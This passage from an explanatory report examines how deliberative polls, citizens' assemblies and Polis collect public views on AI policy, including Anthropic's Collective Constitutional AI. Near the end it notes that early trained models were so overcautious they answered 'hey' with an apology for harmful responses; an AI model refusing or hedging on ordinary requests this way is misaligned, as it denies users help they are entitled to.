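These calculations also probably understate the uncertainty a little, because the researchers used a standard test that treats each person's answers as independent of everyone else's. People who spent a weekend in the same group of ten heard the same stories and persuasive speakers, so their opinions may move together. CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports 166 groups, or about 40 per country.

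Consistency across countries is better evidence than the count. In all four countries, opposition to secretly using past conversations and support for a history that users can delete both grew more among participants than among controls. Each difference was significant in three countries. Such a pattern would rarely arise by chance. It seems safe to conclude that people care more about control over their data once they have talked about it.

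In roughly four out of five comparisons, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of deliberation from chance. Some of these effects may still be real. In the United States, a difference of 0.44 points on whether an assistant should be able to give offensive answers was not significant, so the researchers could easily have missed shifts of almost half a point. They would probably have detected a change of two or three points, and they found none that large.

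Deliberation has produced far bigger changes on other subjects. Bzdek describes *America in One Room*, a deliberative poll for which 523 Americans travelled to Dallas in 2019. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% once participants had considered the cost.

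The two events aren't directly comparable. The Dallas figures describe supporters of one party on some of the most divisive proposals, where opinion had the most room to change, while the chatbot figures are averages for whole countries. Participants in Dallas also met in person. The subject may matter too. Many Republicans in Dallas had worried that immigrants paid no taxes, and the briefing and discussions gave them evidence that immigrants did pay them. Probably no comparable fact about romantic chatbots would have surprised a large share of participants.

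The lab responds to disappointment over the small changes by arguing that an opinion can become a considered judgment without changing. People who still want chatbots to avoid romance after hearing the counter-arguments hold that view on better grounds than before. This is a good reply when the purpose is to establish a mandate. Roughly three-quarters of participants favoured limiting chatbots to friendship, and that majority, like those in the Maryland surveys, is more useful to a legislator because it remained after people had heard the obvious objections.

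But the reply makes it difficult for a deliberative poll to fail, because the organisers can credit deliberation with either changing opinions or confirming them. Participants might also keep their opinions because they weren't listening, so the lab needs some evidence that they took in the arguments.

Knowledge tests provide a little support for Siu's claim that deliberation leaves people better informed. The share of Americans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 34% to 50%, and in Germany it rose from 40% to 60%. But the briefing contained the answers to all five knowledge questions, and half of the Americans still got the hallucination question wrong after the event. Only 24% could say what kind of data language models learn from, up from 20%. Understanding training data would help people judge whether a chatbot is a reliable source of medical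 advice, though they don't need it to have a reasonable opinion about romance with chatbots.

Participants also became more positive about AI. The share of American participants who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54%, and the share also rose in the other three countries. In CDDRL's announcement, Siu takes this as a sign of the value of informed discussion. Another explanation is that more participants had used a chatbot by the second survey, with the American share rising from 60% to 71%. A fair briefing can still make people more favourable to its subject, but growing approval isn't evidence that they understand it better.

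### Later polls on agents and glasses

Meta and the lab held another forum in October 2024 on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering their questions. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 controls. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants preferred to choose what an agent remembers about them rather than have memory on by default. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering, and to tell users when the agents detected emotional cues.

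In November 2025 the lab ran the first Industry-Wide Forum, with 503 participants in the United States and India. Meta took part alongside Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing, and some of them answered participants' questions as experts.

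Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk and repetitive tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture, preferably by asking them instead of guessing from their location or language. Neither summary gives percentages for these preferences, so it is unclear how large or how firm the majorities were. Siu has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a broader agenda.

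As with the finding about approval, adding the user's consent makes almost any proposal in these polls more popular. In the 2023 forum, 43% of Americans wanted chatbots to use people's online activity to personalise conversations, and 71% did if the user gave permission. Participants can favour a permission requirement in a survey without having to click the extra boxes it would add to daily life. People who approve of consent in principle may resent being asked for it ten times a day.

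Another Meta forum, held in November 2025 on AI glasses, came closer to testing what people would tolerate. Its 319 American participants considered three ways for the glasses to decide what to record (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after | Opposed before | Opposed after | Do not know before | Do not know after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
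| The glasses are always processing and decide for themselves | 18% | 16% | 55% | 73% | 13% | 4% |
| The glasses choose, but interrupt the user to ask permission | 41% | 46% | 29% | 33% | 15% | 4% |
| The user controls processing and directs every recording | 73% | 86% | 9% | 3% | 10% | 2% |

Asking for permission was much less popular when it involved an interruption. Some participants may have disliked the interruptions, and others may have disliked that the glasses would have to watch their surroundings to know when to ask. The forum's results can't distinguish between these two objections, but developers can at least learn from them that a permission prompt would not satisfy most people.

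The middle row also shows what happens when undecided people choose a side. Support and opposition both rose by about four or five points because far fewer people answered "do not know". The average rating hardly changed, from 5.57 to 5.61. Someone could truthfully claim either that deliberation increased support for this option or that it increased opposition.

Participants were less clear about who should make the rules. After deliberating, 68% thought that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms. Yet 65% opposed having no rules for public use, so at least 32% held both views. They might have meant that people should be free within some basic limits, such as a ban on secretly recording strangers. But only 39% wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public, and only 24% wanted companies to. Anyone who cited the 65% as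 support for a new law would have to explain why most participants didn't want the government to decide.

The answer was much clearer for schools and workplaces. The share of Americans who wanted these institutions to set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%, which gives a head teacher good grounds for banning the glasses from an exam. A companion report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) covers 261 participants in India, who deliberated in Hindi. They also wanted users to control recording, but the lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that they slightly preferred governments to set the rules in public places. Participants in India also saw a significant role for governments in schools and workplaces. A company selling the same glasses in both countries could reasonably give users the same controls, but it can't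 claim that the two publics agree on who should govern the glasses.

The American report on glasses makes less use of its control group than the 2023 report did. It compares participants with controls before the event, when the two groups differed significantly on only two proposals, but does not subtract the controls' later changes from the participants'. Its significance tests therefore cannot show whether deliberation caused the changes in participants' opinions. Some shifts, such as the 18-point rise in opposition to glasses that decide for themselves, are large enough that deliberation probably had an effect. The smaller shifts might also have occurred among the controls, as did much of the American rise in support for keeping entertaining chatbots to their role.

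Before the event, most of the American participants used a chatbot that answered questions from the briefing, and the groups again had a software moderator. More than 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have been reacting to its prompts to consider opposing arguments, which are part of the design. Still, Meta sells AI glasses, and a critic of the company could use that figure against it. The lab could check the transcripts to see what the software said in the groups where people complained.

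Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) commits Meta only to briefing its product teams on the findings, not to following them or even replying in writing.

### Deliberating on a law

Most of these polls asked what companies should build. In October 2025 the lab held one on a statute, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which regulated software that makes or influences important decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists the topics as AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use AI. A statute has an advantage over principles as a subject for deliberation because it specifies who must do what, so participants could consider whether a landlord should owe a rejected tenant an explanation, and not just whether AI should be fair.

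The poll had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. The Colorado sample is too small to show much about opinion in the state. Even if it were a simple random sample, the margin of error on an even split would be about ±14 points, so 60% support among the participants could mean anything from minority support to a large majority statewide. The national sample is more informative, with a margin of about ±7 points, but Colorado's legislators answer to Colorado voters. The lab's page on the event describes the samples and topics but doesn't give the participants' opinions.

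Soon afterwards, in May 2026, Colorado also replaced the Act with a lighter one centred on disclosure, weeks before the original was due to take effect on 30 June (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). The AI company xAI had sued over the original in April, and the US Justice Department had moved to join the case. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the replacement dropped many of the provisions that xAI had challenged. Participants' considered judgments about the old duties are still relevant to any state considering them, but nobody can cite those judgments as approval of the new law, which participants never saw.

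California chose a different sequence in 2026 for a consultation on AI and the economy. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026) describes a survey open to every Californian in May, with video discussions among a random, representative group planned for June. A warehouse worker could use the survey to raise a problem that officials had missed, and the smaller group could then consider how much it matters and what people would give up to fix it. The order matters because once a deliberative poll has begun, it is too late to add a good idea from one of the small groups to the questionnaire.

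## Citizens' assemblies

The members of a citizens' assembly, usually a few dozen people chosen by lot, draft the recommendations themselves and vote on them, so a good idea from a small group can become part of the result.

Drafting takes time and is hard to do in a large group, so assemblies have fewer members than deliberative polls and meet for longer. Meta's 2023 deliberative poll on chatbots brought 1,545 people together for a weekend. In spring 2026, an assembly of 29 residents of Snohomish County, near Seattle, spent about 40 hours over three weekends on how their county government should use AI. Assemblies rarely have a control group, so they provide little evidence of whether deliberation changed anyone's mind.

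### Selection by lot

Selection usually has two stages. The organiser invites a large random group, then holds a lottery among the people who volunteer. The lottery is weighted so that the final group looks more like the population than the volunteers do.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for each stage of an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people they reached, 734 completed a questionnaire about AI, 177 of those were willing to give up four days, and 40 took part.

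| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Well to the political right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Resident of the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Graduates were more likely than other people to volunteer, so the organisers gave them a lower chance of selection. About 17% of the graduates who volunteered got a seat, compared with about 28% of other volunteers.

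A weighted lottery can correct only for traits that the organisers measured, and only if enough people volunteer. It can't bring in people unwilling to spend two weekends talking about AI. Even the first column of the table represents the population poorly, because only a tenth of those invited answered the questionnaire. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about it.

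Civic Genius, a programme of the American non-profit National Civic League, organised the assembly in Snohomish County. It mailed letters to 15,000 random addresses and used software called Panel to select a representative group, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that the organisers hand-delivered about 250 more letters to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. (Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive spoke at the assembly, supported the article.) Members received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare. Both make it easier for young parents to attend, but $12.50 an hour will not persuade everyone to give up three weekends.

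### From briefing to vote

Members spent most of the first weekend in Snohomish County learning. They heard from academics, people in the AI industry and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate readers and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* reports that the list surprised several members, one of whom wondered why they were there if the county had already made its choices.

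No county employees spoke to the assembly because the county executive kept them away to protect its independence. Nate Nehring, one of the two councilmembers who sponsored the project, had recommended sending IT staff. Independence matters, but members had to write rules for employees they couldn't question. Staff could have told them how much work a rule would create or which decisions software already influenced.

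The choice of speakers can also give critics an easy objection. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, and a professor there gave the introduction to AI, which covered Swiss AI projects. Among other things, the assembly proposed lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they might have wanted the same funding after hearing from someone else. But a politician who opposed the spending could reasonably object that the speaker came from an institution that stood to benefit.

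On the second weekend, Snohomish members acted out scenes such as a heart-attack patient struggling with an automated emergency line. They then wrote ideas on sheets of paper, hung them on the walls and commented on each other's ideas with sticky notes. On the third weekend, they edited the proposals and voted anonymously on their phones. A proposal needed 80% support to pass. Members could watch the count live on a large screen, so early votes may have influenced later ones.

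The question organisers set largely determines how detailed an assembly's proposals can be. The Swiss assembly could discuss anything to do with AI and didn't settle on five issues until the third of its four days. That left one day to write and approve its 20 proposals, and many are broad. For example, members wanted a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, but didn't set a rate or define "lasting". They also urged everyone to keep human friends and avoid humanising AI. A developer couldn't tell from this whether to stop a chatbot from playing a romantic partner.

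Snohomish members had a narrower task, and some resented it. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and came because she opposed AI, wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres. She told KNKX that facilitators kept steering people back to the subject. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the group had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators put them in an appendix. Assembly members can challenge the organiser's agenda in a way that survey respondents can't, but they need the organiser's consent to get their additions into the report.

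### What Snohomish County's assembly recommended

Members passed 35 of more than 50 proposals, as Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*. They wanted humans to make all final decisions, residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks, and a new board of experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's AI.

Barrett and Greene report that one recommendation was unanimous and seven others received more than 95% support. If all 29 members voted each time, each of those seven fell one vote short of unanimity.

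The unanimous recommendation is that the county use AI only if, after it considers matters such as accuracy and accountability, "the tool is the best solution". This is among the least useful recommendations, because an enthusiast and a sceptic could both vote for it and still disagree about whether to buy a particular tool.

Another recommendation is that the county should tell residents immediately, through "plainly stated language or an obvious banner", that they are dealing with an AI system. This is specific enough to act on almost as written, since two people looking at the same county web page would nearly always agree on whether it complied.

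A third proposal would require an employee to "manually verify the outcome and provide an avenue for appeal" whenever an algorithm's result harms a resident. The council could turn this into law once it had defined harm, which would surely include a refused benefit but might not include a permit that arrives a week late.

A high threshold favours wording that nobody objects to. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. The recommendation on audits that won more than 95% support would have auditors evaluate accuracy but sets no error limit. Members did settle their disagreement about email. Some wanted to restrict employees from using AI to answer residents, others only wanted employees to disclose it, and the assembly recommended disclosure.

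The clearest trade-off was over jobs. One proposal was that the county use AI to help its employees, and not to replace "an entire department or position class". Rhodes, though opposed to AI, said the county couldn't afford to keep every employee and also pay for a system that did their work. The proposal got 23 of 29 votes (79%), one short of the 24 it needed. The final report listed it under "broad support", the label for proposals that won more than half the votes but less than 80%. A councilmember who read only the 35 proposals that succeeded would miss that most members wanted this protection.

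### What 29 people can establish

Twenty-nine people are too few to estimate how opinion divides in a county of more than 870,000. Even for a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error on an even split would be about ±18 points. The margin-of-error formula doesn't work for the unanimous vote, where it gives zero. If 10% of residents disagreed with that recommendation, a random group of 29 would still include no dissenters about one time in 20 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

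The 80% threshold partly offsets this weakness. The table shows how often a random group of 29 would give a proposal the necessary 24 votes, depending on what share of residents would support it if they had all gone through the same process.

| Support among all residents after deliberation | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | Less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 80% | 46% |
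| 90% | 94% |

A proposal that most residents would reject after attending the same three weekends therefore has almost no chance of passing. But when a proposal passes, the council can't tell whether 70% or 95% of residents would support it. Failure is also weak evidence that most residents would oppose a proposal, since one with 80% support would fail more often than not.

These figures are also too optimistic, because they would hold only if the members were a random sample who made up their minds separately. The members had all volunteered, and they had spent 40 hours together. A persuasive speaker could sway the whole result in Snohomish County, but only one of 166 groups in Meta's 2023 forum. Youngblood thought the similar ideas from different tables suggested broad appeal, but the tables had heard the same experts, and the facilitators kept moving people between them. A second assembly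 with new members and new speakers would be a much better test.

Drop-out makes the problem worse. The organisers selected 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. If all 40 had voted, a proposal would have needed 32 votes to pass. The proposal on jobs would then have passed if nine of the 11 missing members had supported it, and a proposal that passed with 24 votes would have failed if fewer than eight of them had supported it.

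Dropout can also make the group less representative, despite the weighted lottery. Suppose the organisers had given six of the 40 seats, or 15%, to people under 30, and four of them had left. The other two would have made up 7% of those who stayed. The Swiss organisers drew replacements when people declined, and filled all 40 places. Replacements can be added this way before the first session, but someone who joins on the last weekend has missed the learning phase.

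A group this small can still help a council. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all. By the end, she could see its value for services such as translation, and she cared most about transparency and accountability. A survey might have recorded her as opposed. The council can learn from the assembly what would make AI more acceptable to people like her, even if nobody knows how many of them there are.

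Members also asked questions that officials might not have considered. According to the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, they wanted to know what happens to residents' data when someone buys the company that holds it. Such a question is worth answering even if few people ask it, as is a good point in a public comment letter. Jared Mead, the other sponsoring councilmember, said the members probably knew more about AI than the councilmembers who would vote on their proposals.

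### Follow-up and cost

The county council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to support the assembly, and promised to consider its recommendations but not necessarily adopt them. In *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial published before the assembly met, HeraldNet expected the council to say which proposals it would implement and why. An explanation would at least let members see whether anyone had taken them seriously, which some doubted.

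Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt all the recommendations, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. In July the council formally recognised the assembly's work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). By November it had probably not passed any of the recommendations into law. In *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the think tank New America announced a discussion that month with both sponsoring councilmembers and described the 35 recommendations, but mentioned no legislation based on them.

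Akron, Ohio, has gone further on another subject, housing. Murrey reports in *Akron mayor accepts all 9 housing recommendations from city's Civic Assembly* that the mayor accepted the recommendations about six months after the assembly's 65 members proposed them. The city still has to work out what to do about zoning reform, dedicated housing revenue and repair loans. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, found Americans willing to accept the decisions of deliberative bodies but also raised accountability as a concern.

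The planned evaluation of the Snohomish assembly could answer some questions about the process, such as who dropped out and why. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America, a group that specialises in such assemblies, as the evaluator. FIDE does not appear to have published the evaluation yet. It also advised on the assembly's design, so it will partly be evaluating its own work.

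Five foundations paid for the assembly. Stipends for the 29 people who finished come to $14,500, and the organisers also paid for 15,000 letters, childcare and a team that included eight facilitators. Mead hopes the county will use the model again, though it may then have to fund the assembly itself. Each extra member raises the cost, which is partly why most assemblies stay small. The City of Boulder and the surrounding county, for example, had 43 people meet on seven Saturdays to discuss neighbourhood planning. Online assemblies, like Taiwan's, can be larger.

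### A larger panel and a cheaper one

The European Commission's European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience was larger. It brought together about 150 people from all 27 member states for three sessions between September and November 2026, two in Brussels and one online. That is an average of five or six people per country, too few to compare opinion in, for example, Poland and Portugal.

The panel's members produced 23 recommendations. AI was only one of about ten subjects, alongside social media, inequality and preparedness for crises, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the recommendations fall into four areas. The one on information and technology centres on reliable information, safer online spaces and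 media literacy. Recommendations this general give a developer little guidance on how a chatbot should behave.

The Commission says that the recommendations will inform its work on democratic resilience. iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* points out that handing them over does not in itself lead to new rules. The Commission also ran an online debate that anyone in the EU could join, and ideas from it could feed into the panel's work. It planned to accept contributions until December, but any sent after the panel's last session on 22 November came too late to influence the members.

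In September 2026, 40 residents discussed AI policy at the Utah Solutions Forum, which KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) describes as a citizens' assembly. *He lost his ghost-writing job* (Harkins, 2026) reports that participants called for oversight of data centres, and that they included a ghost-writer and an app designer who had lost their jobs. People in that position can tell the group what help would have been useful, which they couldn't do by ticking a survey box about job losses.

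Utah Common Ground, a coalition of non-profits, had tried a simpler format in the spring. Catherine Eslinger, one of its lead organisers, considers citizens' assemblies costly and inaccessible to many people, and wants a process that small cities can copy. The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* describes an open meeting at a public library in May. Participants listed the benefits and dangers of AI, and agreed by the end that its development should not change human creativity and connection. This was too general to write a rule from, but the facilitator had told them they were only beginning a conversation, not deciding policy.

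Dropping the lottery saves money, but participants then select themselves. The coalition also ran an anonymous online poll in which Utahns could agree or disagree with statements about AI. Of those who responded, 93% supported stronger precautions for young people, 90% wanted protections for workers whose jobs AI threatens, and 77% supported parental controls. But the Snohomish members found it much harder to agree on protecting workers once they had considered who would pay.

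## Methods in which participants write and vote on statements

In some consultations, participants submit short statements about how AI should behave, such as "A chatbot should never tell a user that it loves them", and vote on each other's statements. They can raise problems that the organiser hadn't thought of, nearly as freely as in a comment period. But the organiser counts the votes by a fixed rule, as in a survey, and can recruit a representative sample instead of accepting whoever turns up.

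The best-known tool of this kind is Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012 and was used in Taiwan's debate over how to regulate Uber. In 2023 Anthropic used it in Collective Constitutional AI, which let about 1,000 Americans write principles for a chatbot.

### How Polis works

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method they developed:

1. The organiser writes a prompt and some opening statements, then invites people to take part.
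2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements, but can't reply to anyone else's.
3. Moderators remove statements that are off topic, abusive or unclear. The organiser decides whether new statements appear immediately or only after approval.
4. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. The software leaves out people with fewer than seven votes and fills each blank with the average vote on that statement.
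5. It reduces the table to a flat map using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, and then the next most important direction. People who voted alike end up close together.
6. It sorts the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that best separates them.
7. It produces a report of the statements that set each group apart and the bridging statements that every group tends to support.

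Participants can't reply to each other, which keeps arguments from taking over the conversation. It also means they can answer a misleading statement only by voting against it or writing another. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found a median first visit of about four minutes. Only about 8.5% of participants demonstrably came back, so people who arrive early rarely vote on statements added later. Unless the organiser adds a briefing, the votes are closer to first reactions than to considered judgments.

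The software also has to estimate many missing votes. In Collective Constitutional AI, the average participant voted on 34 of the 275 statements that passed moderation, so almost nine-tenths of the possible votes were missing. More information is lost when the votes are reduced to a two-dimensional map. In the Uber conversation, the first dimension captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second captured 6%, so the groups were based on less than a third of the variation. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data like Polis votes.

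The number of groups deserves particular caution. The software never looks for fewer than two, so it divides people even if they mostly agree. Gelauff found that it had reported exactly two groups in about three-quarters of conversations. The software also builds each new map from the previous one as votes arrive, so the result can depend on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Neither number is necessarily right, but a finding that the public has "two camps" on chatbots may result from how the software works rather than from how opinion is divided.

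### A score for agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by a group-aware consensus score. For each opinion group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The total includes disagreements and passes. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. For example, if only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and that person agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1.

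Suppose 400 people vote on two statements about romantic chatbots, and the software finds one group of 300 and another of 100.

| Statement | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: A chatbot may play a romantic partner for any adult who asks | 285 of 300 | 10 of 100 | 74% | 286/302 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| B: A chatbot playing a romantic partner must regularly say that it is a machine | 200 of 300 | 65 of 100 | 66% | 201/302 × 66/102 ≈ 0.43 |

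Under majority rule, A wins. Polis scores B far higher because 90% of the smaller group did not agree with A. Small and colleagues designed the score to protect minorities in this way, but it also means that 100 people can outweigh 300. That may be fair if the 100 would bear most of the harm, but it is harder to defend if they only dislike what other adults do in private.

Statement B also leaves the main dispute unsettled. A developer can add a disclosure rule with some confidence but still doesn't know whether to offer romantic partners at all. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) raises the related problem that the statements almost everyone approves of may be the less relevant ones, and proposes looking for agreement on the parts of a discussion that matter most. A standard Polis vote can't identify these parts because someone who mildly agrees and someone who cares intensely press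 the same button.

The score also depends on the number of groups. If the larger group in the example split into two equal halves that voted identically, B's score would fall from 0.43 to 0.29 without anyone changing a vote. Scores from different conversations are therefore hard to compare. Because the score is a product, it can also fail to show weak support in one group. For example, 95% agreement in one group and 45% in the other would give about the same score as B. An organiser who wants to claim support in every group should publish the percentage for each.

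Wording can determine whether a statement bridges opposing groups. In the Uber conversation, the company's opponents tended to disagree that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that taxi service could improve. A fixed questionnaire with only the statement about manners would have missed this agreement. But people can agree that a service could improve while wanting quite different improvements.

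Participants may not prefer the way Polis summarises their views. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory (the study of how to combine individual preferences) than by Polis's summary.

### Who decides which statements people see

Polis chooses the next statement partly at random. New statements get a temporary boost, as do those that help to separate the groups, and statements that people agree with appear more often than those they reject. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, other things being equal, a statement that everyone has supported has 121 times the priority of one that everyone has opposed. If the first few participants pass on a statement, it may rarely appear again.

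A software error switched off this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, so every statement was equally likely to appear, regardless of early reactions to it. Few organisers can have known about the error.

About 82% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. The weighting may partly explain this, because unpopular statements are less likely to reach ten votes. Participants may also prefer to write statements that others will like. Broad agreement is normal in a Polis conversation, so it is only weak evidence that the public is unusually united on the subject.

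Organisers influence the result too. In the median conversation, they wrote 23 statements before anyone voted. Voters disagreed with these 29% of the time, compared with 17% for statements from participants. Organisers may write more provocative statements to find out where people disagree.

They also rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, although the share was much lower in most conversations. Participants don't learn whether a moderator accepted their statement. Statements that organisers removed after at least ten votes had drawn more passes than similar statements that stayed, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that organisers were mainly removing statements that people found unclear or irrelevant, rather than ones people opposed. The evidence is weaker for statements that moderators blocked before anyone could vote.

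An organiser who approves few statements gets a more complete set of votes. In conversations where people could get through most of the statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them, compared with 15% in more open-ended conversations. Approving fewer statements leaves the software with fewer missing votes to estimate, but it also gives participants less control over the agenda.

### Collective Constitutional AI

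Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. At the time, Anthropic trained Claude on a list of 58 short principles that its staff had compiled. The aim was to train a model on a list written by the public and compare the results.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing their own, which reduced repetition and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Polis found two opinion groups. The organisers took the statements with the highest consensus scores and merged similar ones, which left 75 principles.

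Anthropic listed its judgment calls in a blog post that preceded its paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*. The table combines that list with details from the paper.

| Decision | What the organisers chose | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Population | US adults, matched on age, gender, income and region | Leaves out the rest of the world; the survey company could not match on race |
| Screening | Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family | Leaves out people whom chatbots may affect but who don't follow the subject |
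| Tool | Polis, after considering one that asks people to choose between pairs of statements | Measures agreement, not priorities |
| Opening statements | 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles | Suggested to early participants what a principle should look like |
| Moderation | The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided what to remove | About three-quarters of the submitted statements did not go forward as written |
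| Cut-off | A consensus score of about 0.723 | Gave the public's list as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's |
| Duplicates | Merged | An idea that many people had separately written counted once |
| Wording | Rewrote each statement as an instruction to choose between responses | Nobody voted on the final text |
| Importance | Gave every principle equal weight | "Least scary" counted as much as "as truthful as possible" |
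| Conflicts | Set no order of priority | The model had to make the trade-offs |
| Training requests | Used the same set for both lists | Some of the public's principles may rarely have applied |
| Balance in training | Gave less weight to data on harmlessness after early versions proved annoying | Developers settled how cautious the model should be |
| Evaluation | Mostly existing tests | None measured whether the model followed its principles |

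The screening questions weaken the claim that the sample represents Americans. Huang and colleagues thought they would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having both read about generative AI and talked about it with friends. The organisers added the screening because people in an unscreened pilot had submitted off-topic and sometimes incoherent statements. They had tried some ways of educating people in the pilot, apparently without success, but a short introduction to chatbots might have solved the problem without excluding anyone.

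During moderation, the organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. Agents that can send email have since made this a practical question, but the project has no usable measure of how people felt about it.

The cut-off score of 0.723 was demanding. With two groups, it requires roughly 85% agreement in both, or at least 72% in one if the other is unanimous. Every principle on the list therefore came from statements with broad support among the participants. But the organisers chose the cut-off so that the number of ideas would match the 95 in Anthropic's list, because they thought a list of similar size was more likely to work in training. If Anthropic's list had been longer, more of the public's ideas would have qualified. The median statement scored 0.70, so some ideas with nearly as much support were left out.

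The search for agreement also removed the hardest choices. One group wanted the AI to put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other didn't. The opposite statement, which put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, also failed to win agreement. The final list supports both the common good and human autonomy but gives no guidance on what to do when they conflict.

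The organisers probably changed some statements more than they intended when they reworded them. For example, they turned "The AI should never sexually harass users" into an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaced an absolute ban with a comparison between two responses, based on how users would see them.

### The two lists and the two models

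By the organisers' count, about half of the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused on what to avoid.

The lists differed on relationships with chatbots. Anthropic's list included an instruction to prefer the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user". The public's list had no equivalent, but it included principles favouring friendly responses that promoted good mental health, respected personal boundaries and did not lead a person on. Someone could cite these principles for or against a chatbot that plays a romantic partner.

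Anthropic then trained one model on each list, keeping everything else the same. For each sample request, a grading model decided which of two responses better fitted a principle. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for previous harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training.

| Test | Model trained on the public's list | Model trained on Anthropic's list |
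|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in human comparisons | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, in human comparisons | 0 | 22 |

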